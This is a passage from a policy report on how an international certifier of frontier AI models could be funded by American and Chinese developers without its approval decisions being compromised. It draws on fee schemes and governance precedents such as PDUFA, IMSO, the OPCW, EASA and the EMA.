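| Staffing priorities | Enough examiners for new applications | Fees that may pay only for new applications |

Drug companies already negotiate with the FDA over review methods. The proposed letter would make several newer methods part of routine review, including computer models of how a drug works and evidence from ordinary medical care. Companies often know these methods well, so the FDA should listen to them. A certifier should likewise ask AI developers for advice, since they know a lot about testing models. But that advice is harder to reject when developers give it while negotiating the certifier's budget.

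Confidentiality matters most to people outside the talks. At an April 2026 meeting, consumer groups told the FDA that they were concerned about transparency and wanted independent researchers to have access to data (FDA, 2026). An AI certifier would hold even more sensitive information, and developers could use the need to protect it as an excuse to hide embarrassing results too.

Staffing priorities are the least visible of these terms. The FDA's agreement for 2023 to 2027 pays for 352 new positions to support particular initiatives. According to the agency's performance report, some important work has no PDUFA goal, including continued safety monitoring of drugs already on sale. The FDA still does this work, and some of the fees pay for it. But a manager who is short of staff may well move people to the tasks that Congress and the industry measure. At an AI certifier, new applications could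 similarly take people away from checking models that millions already use.

Developers would also have a more direct stake in the terms than drug companies do. In fiscal 2025, companies paid annual fees for about 2,800 drug products, and trade associations represent many of those companies. FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2026) lists a representative of BIO, one such association, presenting the proposals alongside FDA officials. In the invented example with ten developers, three companies would pay 75 percent of the fees. Each of the three could negotiate with its next model in mind and could know which rivals a change in scope would hurt.

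### Rules that limit the bargain

Governments should fix the certifier's budget before anyone discusses fees with developers. They could base it on the number of models they expect and the staff needed to examine them properly, and invite public comments on the estimate. Developers could argue that the estimate was too high, but they couldn't offer another $20 million in return for a shorter deadline. Governments might still pass on requests from their own companies, so they should publish the reasons for any change to the budget.

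A formula should then convert the budget into fees. PDUFA is a good model, and is stricter than FINRA's practice of proposing its own fees for the SEC to review. Suppose the certifier's budget is $200 million, prices and pay rise by 5 percent, and governments expect six more applications at a direct cost of $3 million each. The next budget is $228 million, and every company can check the arithmetic. A developer could challenge a mistake in its own revenue figure, but could not negotiate its share.

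The formula should include an upper limit on the reserve as well as a lower one, so that the certifier can't keep collecting money it doesn't need. The FDA had forecast that its reserve would exceed the limit by the time it set fees for 2027. The application fee then fell by 1.7 percent and the annual fee by 5.7 percent. A certifier shouldn't copy the part of PDUFA's formula that adds money for staff and projects agreed with industry, because that would bring back negotiation with the developers it certifies.

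The fee agreement should contain no performance goals. A deadline in that agreement would put pressure on examiners even if firewalls inside the certifier kept them away from fee collection, because the whole organisation would have promised to meet it. A certifier funded mostly by a levy still needs targets for how long examinations should take, but governments can set those targets separately, after hearing from developers and from people whom a dangerous model could harm. Governments can then relax a target that proves too short without renegotiating fees.

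An AI certifier should publish minutes of any fee talks with developers, including each company's requests and the certifier's replies. The FDA already posts notes of its meetings with industry. An AI certifier could go further by letting independent researchers and consumer groups attend the same meetings as developers. The FDA invites such groups to separate sessions, which makes it harder for them to object before a compromise is nearly finished.

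Finally, the authority to charge fees should have no expiry date. Governments could review the scheme every five years, with the existing formula staying in force until they agreed on a new one. A bad formula could then survive for years if they couldn't agree. PDUFA's expiry date forces Congress to look at the scheme regularly, and the last renewal introduced the minimum reserve. But with an expiry date, an international certifier would need several governments to act in time, so a lapse would be much more likely.

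Permanent authority would also need to cover spending the fees. Congress has to approve the amount of PDUFA fees each year, and the FDA still holds $79 million that it can't use because past collections exceeded the approved amounts.

An expiry date for the fees would be most dangerous if developers could release models without a certificate once the certifier had run out of money. Unlike drug companies, they could then let the fee talks fail without delaying their products.

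## Collecting from American and Chinese developers together

Most of the certifier's fees would come from American and Chinese companies, and either government could stop its own companies from paying. The certifier could easily manage without the $7 million that the three Chinese developers pay in the invented example. But if only American companies paid, it would have trouble convincing Beijing, or anyone else, that it was international.

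### Three routes for the money

Developers could pay the certifier directly, under laws passed in both countries. No finance ministry would handle the money, and the certifier wouldn't have to wait for a legislature to pass a budget. A developer could still pay late, and its government could forbid the payment or deter banks from processing it. In 2025 the United States put financial sanctions on the chief prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court. Sanctions on the certifier could stop American developers from paying even if they wanted to.

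Alternatively, each government could collect from its own developers and forward the total. The two governments, rather than any single company, could then threaten the certifier. In the United States the money would usually depend on Congress, because the Constitution lets funds leave the Treasury only when Congress has appropriated them. Congress could pass a permanent appropriation, but a later Congress could repeal it. A president can also withdraw the country from the arrangement, as Donald Trump ordered for the World Health Organization on his first day back in office in January 2025.

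Governments sometimes fail to pay even tiny sums. The treaty against biological weapons has a small secretariat and no inspectors. According to Arms Control Law's *CWC 20th anniversary* (2017), Brazil's unpaid dues were $298,459, or 78.6 percent of a deficit that put the staff's contracts in doubt. Brazil had paid late, in part or not at all in nearly every year since 2001. A debt like that can threaten staff jobs even if it comes from budget trouble at home and has nothing to do with the treaty.

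The last route is a pair of national funds with matched contributions. Each fund could release its money only when the other does, so that neither country pays for a certifier the other has abandoned. If contributions are proportional to each country's AI revenue, every $1 from China would release about $28 from the United States. Beijing could then freeze $16 million of American money by holding back one monthly instalment of $580,000.

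Equal contributions would remove that imbalance but burden the Chinese developers more heavily. Each fund would owe $100 million, which is 0.05 percent of the American developers' AI revenue and 1.4 percent of the Chinese developers'. The Chinese government could cover most of the Chinese share from taxes, and it might want to, since it already pays about 20 percent of the United Nations' regular budget, close to the American 22 percent. But it would probably expect as much influence as the American government in return.

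| Route | Who can stop the money | How much they can stop | What they might get for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | A developer, its bank or its government | $5m a month from A, under $0.1m from J | Gentler treatment of one company, or of one country's companies if the government steps in |
| Collection by governments | A finance ministry or legislature | $193m a year from the US, $7m from China | A say in the budget, rules and senior appointments |
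| Matched national funds | Either government | The whole $200m | A veto over the certifier's work |

Having developers pay the certifier directly looks best when the payers are so unequal. A government could still block the payments, but it would have to do so openly, by passing a law or imposing sanctions. If the fees went through governments instead, a finance ministry could hold up a transfer for months and blame procedure.

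### How satellite operators pay for their overseer

The companies whose satellites carry distress calls from ships already pay an international overseer directly. That overseer, the International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO), is based in London and has 112 member states. Governments once ran those satellites jointly. They later moved the business into a private company, Inmarsat, and kept IMSO to make sure the safety services continued.

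IMSO's *Convention on the International Mobile Satellite Organization* (2024) requires the companies to pay for this oversight, including its share of the costs of staff and member-state meetings. Governments pay only to send their own delegates. Each government has one vote in IMSO's Assembly, regardless of how much its companies pay. The Assembly decides how to divide the costs and takes important decisions by a two-thirds majority. An AI certifier would need a similar voting rule if Chinese developers paid 3.5 percent of its budget and the Chinese government wanted an equal say.

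IMSO's *General Information and Financial Statements* (2026) shows that satellite companies contributed £1.22 million in 2025, of which IMSO counted £361,000 as overpaid. Overseeing the companies cost IMSO £943,000, or about $1.3 million, which is less than 1 percent of the certifier's illustrative budget. Only two companies, Inmarsat and Iridium, currently share the annual bill. Iridium is American, and Inmarsat now belongs to the American firm Viasat. With two payers, the concentration index for these contributions can't be below 0.5.

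IMSO manages this dependence through its contracts. Under its *Reference Public Services Agreement* (2026), each company pays a fixed annual fee in sterling, set by the Assembly's formula. A company must give at least five years' notice to leave. If it loses its recognition because it won't correct a failure, it keeps paying until the end of IMSO's two-year budget period. IMSO can only recommend withdrawing recognition. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, makes the decision.

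Governments can leave IMSO much faster than companies can, because a state's withdrawal takes effect as soon as its notice arrives. If an AI certifier used similar contracts and the United States left the certifier's treaty, American developers would still owe their fees unless American law forbade them to pay. Disputes under IMSO's contract go to arbitration in London, and the company bears the costs, including IMSO's reasonable legal fees. Until 2025 IMSO also kept £100,000 in reserve to enforce its earlier contract with Inmarsat.

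The contract requires IMSO to get a company's written consent before sharing confidential information with member states, and to keep its warning letters secret. Similar terms would suit AI developers better than the public, because a certifier bound by them might be unable to tell governments about a dangerous model.

### BeiDou's long entry

China's BeiDou satellite system shows how a Chinese company could join such an arrangement, and how long it can take. Inmarsat had a monopoly on satellite distress services until 2018, when the IMO recognised Iridium. SatNews (2018) reported that the US government had sponsored Iridium's application. An IMO sub-committee had already accepted BeiDou's request for an evaluation, according to Capacity Media's *Inmarsat loses GDMSS monopoly as Iridium and BeiDou enter maritime safety market*.

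BeiDou paid for its own evaluation. IMSO (2024) recorded £61,020 in income from the evaluation in 2021 and £76,977 in 2022, almost exactly what the work cost. In November 2022 IMO recognised BeiDou's service for an area covering China and the seas around it. IMO's *Statement of Recognition of Maritime Mobile Satellite Services* (2022) notes that BeiDou's operator, China Transport Telecommunication Information Group, was ready to accept IMSO's oversight and sign the contract.

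The annual fee is due only once IMSO issues a letter of compliance, and it had not issued one by the end of 2025, more than three years later. In its accounts, IMSO attributes the delay to "pending implementation issues". In October 2025, IMSO's *Official visit of the Director General to China* (2025) said BeiDou would join "soon". In June 2026, IMSO's *Satellite communications play a vital role in safeguarding lives at sea* (2026) still referred to just two recognised providers, Inmarsat and Iridium.

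A Chinese company has paid an international overseer in London whose regular payers are its American-owned competitors. At the end of 2025, IMSO still held £203,762 of BeiDou money that it had not yet earned. There is no evidence in the record that payment caused the delay. But BeiDou has paid only for its own evaluation so far, and it will be harder when three rivals have to divide one annual bill.

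The precedent is also limited because AI examiners may see methods that a rival would want. IMSO checks whether a service works, for example whether a company can restore it within an hour of a major failure, and it can do that without learning how to build a better satellite. Still, a company can find such oversight worth renewing. Inmarsat signed a new contract in September 2025, with Viasat's chief executive in the delegation, according to IMSO's *Viasat+Inmarsat reaffirms commitment to GMDSS* (2025).

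### Charging states for chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention required any government that declared chemical weapons to pay for destroying them. The government also had to pay for verification of their storage and destruction, unless the executive council of the OPCW, the convention's inspectorate, decided otherwise. A similar rule applied to factories that had made the weapons. Countries without chemical weapons therefore didn't have to pay most of the cost of checking other countries' weapons.

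Rival states accepted this principle. The United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles of chemical weapons, both took on the duty to pay, and Japan pays to destroy those its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. But these states had already agreed to get rid of the weapons, and the inspections checked that they did so, whereas AI developers would be paying a certifier that might keep their best product off the market.

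Most of the OPCW's money still came from member states' assessed contributions. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* puts the organization's regular budget for 2021 at €71.7 million, financed mainly by these contributions and by member states' reimbursements for verification. The amount the United States owed could change from year to year with the amount of inspection.

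The OPCW had trouble with reimbursement because it had to pay its inspectors first and recover the money later. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, found that the OPCW had overestimated how much it would recover. Budget problems had already forced the OPCW to cut inspections in 2001. An AI certifier could avoid covering costs upfront by charging developers in advance, as the European Union does with American and Chinese platforms.

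This income also disappears when the work ends. The United States, the last state with declared weapons left to destroy, finished in 2023 (OPCW, 2024), and reimbursements have since shrunk to almost nothing. The fall did little harm because the OPCW had other money and fewer weapons to inspect. A certifier couldn't count on its workload falling with its income, since developers may pause training while their existing models remain in use.

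### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) shows that American and Chinese companies can support a common safety body without a treaty. Nuclear operators founded it in 1989, after the Chernobyl disaster, and fund it through membership fees. Teams drawn largely from other operators visit a plant, watch how its staff work and recommend improvements.

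Nuclear operators have a strong reason to cooperate, because a serious accident anywhere can turn the public against nuclear power everywhere. AI developers may have a similar interest in preventing a catastrophe. But American and Chinese power companies rarely compete for the same customers, while AI developers compete worldwide.

WANO also has much less power than a certifier would. It keeps its plant reviews confidential and can't shut down a reactor. Operators might be less frank, and less willing to pay, if a bad review could stop them from selling electricity. WANO is therefore stronger evidence that rivals will fund shared advice than that they will fund a certifier that could rule against them.

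### What could block the payments

Only some American restrictions on Chinese companies stop payments. The Commerce Department's Entity List, which includes the Chinese developer Zhipu, limits what others may export to a company, but the company can still pay bills abroad. Blocking sanctions from the Treasury are far more serious because American banks, which handle most international dollar payments, would have to freeze a sanctioned developer's money.

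The certifier could bill in another currency, as IMSO does, but many foreign banks would also turn away a sanctioned customer. A standing permission from the US Treasury would work better. Since December 2022 the Treasury has had general licences that let the UN and certain other international bodies carry on official business under many of its sanctions programmes. The certifier's founders could ask for the same treatment, including for fees from sanctioned developers. Maritime safety has a comparable exception for distress calls. In tests in December 2025 and January 2026, IMSO confirmed that these calls still work from ships' terminals restricted for commercial or regulatory reasons.

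Chinese payment rules would add paperwork but wouldn't normally stop developers from paying the fees. A company that sends more than $50,000 abroad for services generally has to file details with the tax authorities, and its bank checks the paperwork. Chinese businesses do this routinely. Beijing could still use the checks to hold up a payment, so the agreement should oblige both governments to approve fees in advance.

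Antitrust law is a bigger problem if developers set up the scheme themselves. The Associated Press reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said safety work did not have to wait for one.

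The allegation may fail, but a voluntary certifier would give such plaintiffs more evidence than public statements do, because rival developers would be jointly paying a body that could delay products, including those of companies outside the group. A levy required by law is much safer because paying it requires no agreement with competitors. Each developer should also send its financial data to the certifier separately. If the certifier published bills based on current figures, developers could use the fee formula to work out a rival's latest AI revenue, so it should base the bills on older figures.

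American developers might also object to paying for their Chinese rivals' examinations. Suppose the three Chinese developers submit six of the year's 20 models. Examining those six costs about $18 million directly, but the three developers would pay only $7 million under a pure revenue levy. The earlier mix of a $3 million application fee and a $140 million levy would largely resolve this objection, because the Chinese developers would then pay $22.9 million, or 11 percent of the budget. J would owe $6.7 million of that if it submitted two models. This is an affordable 0.67 percent of its revenue, but a far higher rate than American developers would pay.

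### What could block the agreement

Even if every developer paid, the American and Chinese governments might not let the certifier do its work. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export even within the United States. If the Commerce Department again put export controls on models, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June, a Chinese examiner might need an American licence to test them. Chinese law requires a security review before companies send important data abroad, and forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without approval.

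The two secure facilities in the middle cost estimate, one in each country, would solve part of this, but the certifier would still have to decide who works in them. If examiners tested only their own country's models, each government would have to trust the other's citizens to report honestly. Mixed teams would be more believable, but each side would suspect the other's examiners of spying.

The United States also has more to lose from a joint examination. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have released many of their models openly, so anyone can download and study them. The leading American developers mostly keep theirs secret. A joint examination would let Chinese examiners study systems they couldn't otherwise see, while the Americans would learn less. An American president could reasonably consider that a bad trade even if China paid half the cost.

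Open models are easier to test, since the certifier can download them without anyone's permission. But withdrawing a certificate after release doesn't remove the copies, so the certifier would have to examine the model before release, which requires the developer's cooperation. A levy on the original developer's sales may also raise very little from an open model that millions use, because other companies can run it and keep the revenue.

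Access to advanced chips could give China a reason to accept these terms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes an agreement under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the chips. The offer would be more tempting if China had no other way to get them, but in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. Belfield thought governance could focus on five to ten very large companies because frontier training needed so much computing. He also accepted that large gains in efficiency would weaken the case for a system built on computing power, and Anthropic's recent training figures suggest such gains.

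Diplomacy between the United States and China has so far produced little that a certifier could build on. Officials from the two countries held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was useful, but it didn't create inspectors or a shared budget.

The Trump administration has been hostile to the idea of an international regulator. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

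China has built its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025 with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. If the organization began to certify models, the US government would probably require a separate treaty before letting American developers pay it. The Chinese government would likewise object to its developers paying a US-led forum, such as the one Altman has proposed.

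### Whether joint payment could work

The argument for joint payment is that similar payments are already common. BeiDou's operator has paid an overseer in London, American and Chinese platforms pay the same fee in Brussels, and nuclear operators from both countries pay dues to WANO. The Chinese developers' share would also be small at first, so neither side would risk much. If the two governments wanted the certifier, their lawyers could probably solve the banking, sanctions and antitrust problems within a year or two.

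Sceptics can reply that these schemes avoid the hardest part of the AI problem, which is that no single authority governs both the American and Chinese markets. The EU can make foreign platforms pay because they want European customers and one authority governs that market. IMSO benefits from IMO's rules on which satellite services ships can rely on for distress calls. An AI developer could ignore the certifier and still sell at home, unless its own government required a certificate. The BeiDou case also suggests that even a friendly process can take eight years.

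The sceptics are right about the present, but they object more to the agreement itself than to the payments. Lower fees wouldn't persuade the US government to admit Chinese examiners, and a larger Chinese contribution might make it more suspicious. The founders should therefore settle what the certifier may see and who governs it before they spend much time on the fee formula.

They could also begin with something less sensitive than testing models. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that standards agreed between the United States and China would work best for procedures that build trust, such as plans for responding to an incident. It considers safety thresholds for frontier models better suited to a group of like-minded countries. A joint certifier could check that developers in both countries had rehearsed their incident plans,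 much as IMSO watches satellite companies practise restoring their services. It could do this without seeing how anyone trained a model.

Such a body might cost no more than the low estimate of $59 million. Under the revenue formula, the three Chinese developers would together owe about $2 million a year, and neither government could plausibly cite the fees as its reason for refusing to join.

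## Separating the money from the decision

Even if both governments joined and every developer paid, an examiner who found a serious fault in A's newest model might still wonder how refusing to certify it would affect the certifier's budget. A firewall is a rule or structure that keeps the people who decide on approvals from knowing, setting or benefiting from the certifier's revenue. A certifier could build one from several safeguards, but it would need most of them at once because each removes only one temptation.

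### Fixing and pooling the fees

If governments fix the fees in advance and developers owe them whatever the certifier finds, the certifier and the developer can't bargain over a result. A developer can still lobby for a smaller certification budget the next year. A guaranteed fee also gives examiners no reason to be thorough, since it pays the same for careless work as for good work.

A pooled fund puts some distance between the certifier and the developers. Developers pay into an account run by a separate body, which pays the certifier. The certifier never bills a developer, so its managers have no unpaid invoices to discuss with a developer's executives. However, the certifier now depends on the fund, so anyone who controls the fund's board can put pressure on the certifier.

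Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a fund of this kind for AI in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. They worry that the organisations that assess AI models are mostly small and could easily come to depend on one developer's contracts. They compare this with the case of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud.

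1. The leading developers pay in, for example, 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 levels of spending, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million each. Philanthropists could add to it.
2. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, brings the founding members together and provides the first money, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund.
3. An independent non-profit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie think this would also ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their money.
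4. The fund defines who qualifies as an assessor. Candidates need good internal security and experience of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The fund also approves the methods they may use.
5. The fund, not the developer, chooses each assessor and pays it. Assessors move to a different developer after a set period, much as companies listed in Britain have to change auditors.
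6. Assessors can report interference through a protected channel, and developers that retaliate face sanctions.

The rate is about right for the certifier, since raising $200 million at 0.05 percent takes $400 billion of spending, about what Abecassis and colleagues estimate was spent on American and Chinese AI infrastructure in 2025. But not all of that money came from frontier developers. Capital spending is also a poor measure of a developer's size, because a developer that rents computing power from a cloud company has little capital spending of its own. The fund's income would also fall whenever developers slowed down, as it would with a fee on training runs.

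The proposal is weakest on who controls the fund. If an industry association recruits the members and supplies the first money, developers will have a lot of influence over which non-profit runs it and which assessors qualify. They could keep out a strict assessor by requiring experience it doesn't have. It is also unclear who would punish a developer for retaliating, since a member of a voluntary fund can leave. Governments could solve both problems by making payment compulsory and appointing the fund's board.

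The plan would also do less for a sole certifier than for today's assessors. Its best feature is that developers can't choose who examines them, and with only one certifier they would have no choice anyway. The fund could still be useful if it also hired outside teams to repeat some of the certifier's examinations, since those teams wouldn't be paid by the certifier they were checking.

With or without a fund, the certifier can keep bills, arrears and revenue forecasts away from its examiners and from the panel that decides on approvals. An examiner who doesn't know that a developer is disputing its bill can't go easy on that developer to settle the dispute. This safeguard costs little, but someone at the top has to see both the accounts and the work, and that person can tell staff to "be realistic" without naming a company. The panel should therefore have the final say, and the certifier's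 head should not be able to dismiss its members.

### Examiners' assignments, pay and careers

Random assignment, which was part of the Gujarat reforms, stops a developer from choosing its examiner. Rotation keeps an examiner from working with one company long enough to befriend its staff. Neither weakens a motive for leniency that all examiners share, such as wanting their employer to stay solvent.

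Rotation is also harder when there are few examiners and few developers. In the middle cost estimate, about 80 examiners work in five teams of 15. If the certifier drew a team at random for each model, a developer would have a one-in-five chance of getting the same team twice in a row. At three models a year, almost every team would have examined every developer within about four years. If the American and Chinese governments let only their own citizens examine their companies' models, there would be even fewer teams to choose from. Developers may also object to rotation because it exposes their secrets to more people.

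The certifier should not tie anyone's pay to its income or to the number of models it approves. This would remove the personal reward for leniency, but the certifier could still pay bonuses for accuracy, like those in Gujarat. Fear of losing a job is harder to remove. A's $60 million in the invented example would pay for 100 of the 150 technical staff in the middle estimate, so even an examiner on a fixed salary might easily see that losing that money would put their job at risk. Long employment contracts would help, if the certifier had the money to honour them.

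Koivula and Tlaie point out that some of the best assessors will come from AI companies and will own shares that they can't sell for some time. Banning assessors from owning shares would exclude many of them. Keeping a former OpenAI employee away from OpenAI's models wouldn't be enough, because their shares might also rise if the certifier refused a model from Anthropic. With so few competitors, a stake in one of them is a conflict of interest in nearly every examination. The certifier could require new staff to sell their shares within a few months, and national laws could require developers to let them.

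Examiners may also hope to work for a developer later. A waiting period, perhaps of a year on full pay, would make it harder for a developer to reward a favourable finding with a job. If 15 of the 150 technical staff left each year, paying all 15 to wait would cost about $9 million, or 4.5 percent of the illustrative budget. But a developer can hold a job open for a year, and a strict rule may put off the applicants the certifier most needs. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations suggests making evaluation a career, with stable jobs and scholarships for people who agree to serve, so that fewer examiners see the work as a step towards a job at a developer.

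### Published reasons and appeals

If the certifier publishes its reasons, outsiders can compare its decisions. If it passed developer A's model with a weakness that had failed developer J's, J and journalists would notice. This discourages favours, including those with motives that no rule about money covers. Reasons for approvals matter more than reasons for refusals, because a favour to a large payer would normally be an approval.

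The certifier couldn't publish everything, since a full account of how a model helps someone build a weapon would be dangerous. The article for the Council on Foreign Relations proposes tiers of disclosure, with public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. It recommends setting these tiers from the start, because officials tend to classify more and more when there are no limits. That is sensible, but a one-word public rating would give outsiders too little information to detect whether the certifier had favoured a developer.

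An appeal protects a developer from an examiner who is biased or wrong, and lets it challenge a refusal that it thinks was retaliation for a late fee. But appeals can make a certifier more lenient, because only refusals will lead to appeals. In the middle estimate each appeal costs the certifier $2 million, so passing a doubtful model is cheaper than refusing it. Governments could correct this by also letting a member state, or a public-interest group with a serious case, appeal against an approval. Appeals should also have a separate budget, so that examiners don't lose staff when a developer sues.

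### Europe's aviation and medicines regulators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs, and most of its money comes from the companies it certifies. Its founding law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), separates that money from the agency's other income. Fees must cover the full cost of the work they fund, without building up a significant surplus. The agency may use them only for that work, so it can't spend them on writing safety rules. The European Commission sets the amounts after consulting the agency, so EASA's managers can't offer a manufacturer a discount.

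European Union law also lets EASA accept voluntary contributions only if they don't compromise its independence and impartiality. It sets no such condition for fees, presumably because companies have to pay them and can't use them to ask for favours.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2347* (2025) sets EASA's current fees. The maker of an airliner heavier than 150 tonnes pays about €2.9 million (about $3.3 million) a year while EASA examines the design, which is close to the direct cost of examining an AI model in the middle estimate. At the other end, the maker of a balloon pays €10,360. Companies normally pay before the work starts, and EASA can reject an application if the money hasn't arrived within 30 days of the invoice. The agency keeps fees in a separate account and reports each year on the costs behind them to the Commission, its own board and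 a body that represents the industry.

The fees are not quite neutral, however. If EASA rejects the airliner after 100 days, it keeps only 100 days' worth of the annual fee, or about €790,000. For some smaller jobs it keeps half. This is fair to the applicant, since EASA has done less work, but a quick refusal brings in less than a long examination. An approval also leads to annual fees for as long as the company holds the certificate. EASA keeps charging those fees while a certificate is suspended but not after revoking it, so it loses income when it revokes one. An AI certifier could avoid this by charging a levy that doesn't depend on the number of certificates a developer holds.

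EASA's rules on appeals are better balanced. A company pays a charge to appeal, which discourages appeals meant only to cause delay, and EASA refunds the charge if the company wins.

EASA's *Statement of revenue and expenditure for the 2026 financial year* (2026) forecasts €171.3 million in fees and charges, 22 percent more than the 2025 estimate. That is 66 percent of a €259.1 million budget, or 77 percent without a €37.6 million accounting entry for "budgetary corrections". The EU contributes €45.2 million. According to *EASA feedback on Fees and Charges 2026*, from the airline association ERA, a study group set up by EASA's board had recommended that income should cover all costs and that airspace users should help fund some regulatory work. So even an agency that separates its public money from its fees can come under pressure to use industry money for more of its work.

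EASA's auditors have found gaps in how it manages its fees, but nothing scandalous. The European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU agencies for the 2024 financial year* (2025) gave clean opinions on EASA's accounts, income and payments. In 2016 the auditors had complained that EASA had built up a €52 million surplus from industry-funded work and had no rule on what to do with it. EASA now has a rule, and the surplus has fallen from 31 to 23 percent of its budget. In 2022 the auditors found that EASA kept no record of its checks on whether it was collecting fees correctly, and it has since fixed that.

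These audits test whether the accounts are accurate and the transactions legal, not whether EASA is gentler with companies that pay it more. The European Court of Auditors came closer to that question in *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (2012), which concluded that none of the four agencies examined handled conflicts of interest adequately. EASA did worst. It had no policy of its own on conflicts, and didn't collect declarations of interests from its staff, board, appeal board or experts. The fieldwork ended in 2011, so the report can't show how EASA handles conflicts today, but it is a useful warning that the founders of a certifier could write careful rules about fees and neglect conflicts of interest among the people who make the decisions.

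The same audit covered the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which works rather like a pooled fund. Drug companies pay the agency, which pays national regulators to do much of the assessment, so a company never pays its assessor directly. According to EMA's *Funding*, fees and charges provide about 91.5 percent of the agency's €615.5 million budget for 2026, and the agency expects to pass on €240.4 million to the national regulators.

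The auditors found a different conflict of interest in this arrangement. Representatives of the national regulators made up most of EMA's board, which decided how much to pay those regulators and had rejected a proposal to base the payments on actual costs. Pooling had distanced the drug companies from their assessors, but it had let the regulators, who employed those assessors, help set their own payments. An AI fund should therefore keep both the developers and the certifier off its board.

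EMA had better conflict-of-interest rules for individuals than EASA did. By 2012, EMA was publishing every expert's interests and assigned risk level, and had a procedure for handling experts who broke its trust. It also restricted experts whose institutions received funding from a drug company or whose families had a direct interest. An AI certifier could copy these rules almost word for word.

### When everyone knows who pays

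A sceptic can object that this secrecy is pointless with only ten payers. EASA collects fees from a wide range of manufacturers, from makers of airliners to makers of propellers, but the certifier's examiners would know that A was its largest source of money without seeing a bill. Newspapers report A's revenue and the fee formula is public, so anyone could work out that A pays about 30 percent of the fees.

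The objection is correct on this point. Hiding payment data can conceal whether developer A paid on time this month, but not that the certifier would be in trouble without A's fees. Hiding the developer's name wouldn't work either, because examiners would need its training records and would probably recognise its model within minutes.

But most of the safeguards don't depend on examiners being ignorant.

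| Safeguard | Does it work when everyone knows who pays? |
|---|---|
| Fees fixed in advance | Yes, for the current year |
| Pooled fund | Yes, if payment is compulsory and developers don't control the board |
| Random assignment and rotation | Yes against personal ties, no against worries about the budget |
| Hidden payment data | Barely |
| Pay unrelated to income | Yes against greed, no against fear of job cuts |
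| Limits on shares and later jobs | Yes |
| Published reasons and appeals | Yes, if they cover approvals too |

Publishing the reasons for each decision is the most reliable safeguard, because it exposes a favour whether or not the examiner knew who was paying. Rules on examiners' shareholdings and jobs also work, since they remove a personal gain unrelated to the certifier's budget. ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, knew which firms paid it large fees and still fined three of them.

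None of the safeguards in the table deals with the fear that the whole organisation will shrink if A, B and C turn against it. That fear is reasonable, and honest staff may act on it because they believe that a smaller certifier would be bad for the world and that refusing to certify one borderline model isn't worth the risk.

### Paying for core work with public money

In their July 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy propose a separation that goes further. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser of the US standards agency. The article responds to Hassabis's plan for a body modelled on FINRA. All three writers doubt that independent board members are enough, because members' interests can change and the board can gradually lose sight of the public's priorities, which they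 call "composition drift".

They propose splitting the work into three functions with separate finances. Only non-industry money would fund the safety specifications, which define what counts as safe and as properly tested. Developers would pay for shared test equipment and software, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons, so that different evaluators' results were comparable. Institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations. One suggested pairing is RAND, a research organisation with experience of classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which specialises in civil rights.

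They also want each developer to commit, in a single agreement, to several years of funding and to sharing its models, including ones it uses only internally. The developer then couldn't keep paying while quietly shutting examiners out, or give them access while cutting their funding. This is a good answer to METR's dependence on developers for access, but it would be less useful near the end of each agreement, when a developer could threaten to withdraw both funding and access at once. A law that made both compulsory wouldn't have that weakness.

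The plan is vaguer about who would pay the evaluators. This matters because evaluators cost far more than equipment. In the middle estimate, computing and secure facilities come to about $48 million, including their share of the reserve. If developers paid only for those, governments would have to provide about $150 million a year for everything else. Developers could also influence examinations through the equipment, since a company that helps build a test learns what it measures. The certifier would need some tests of its own that developers had neither paid for nor seen.

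A cheaper version would use public money only for the people who write the standards, decide on approvals and hear appeals. Suppose this covered the 70 technical staff who aren't needed for routine examinations, 20 other staff and the appeals budget. It would cost about $63 million a year, including a reserve, and developers would pay the other $134 million. If A stopped paying its 30 percent, the certifier would lose about $40 million and would have to examine fewer models, but the people deciding whether to pass A's next model would keep their jobs and budget.

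Unlike the other safeguards, public funding of the core makes the decision-makers' budget independent of developers' payments, so it works even if every examiner knows each company's share. A firewall only limits what staff know about those payments or gain from them. A levy that merely passes through a treasury on its way to the certifier doesn't count as public money, because the amount would still fall when developers paid less.

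The protection would fail if governments let a certifier run out of examiners after it was cut off from A's money. A panel that can't be pressured is little use if nobody has tested the model it is judging, so the rule keeping unexamined models off the market would still be essential.

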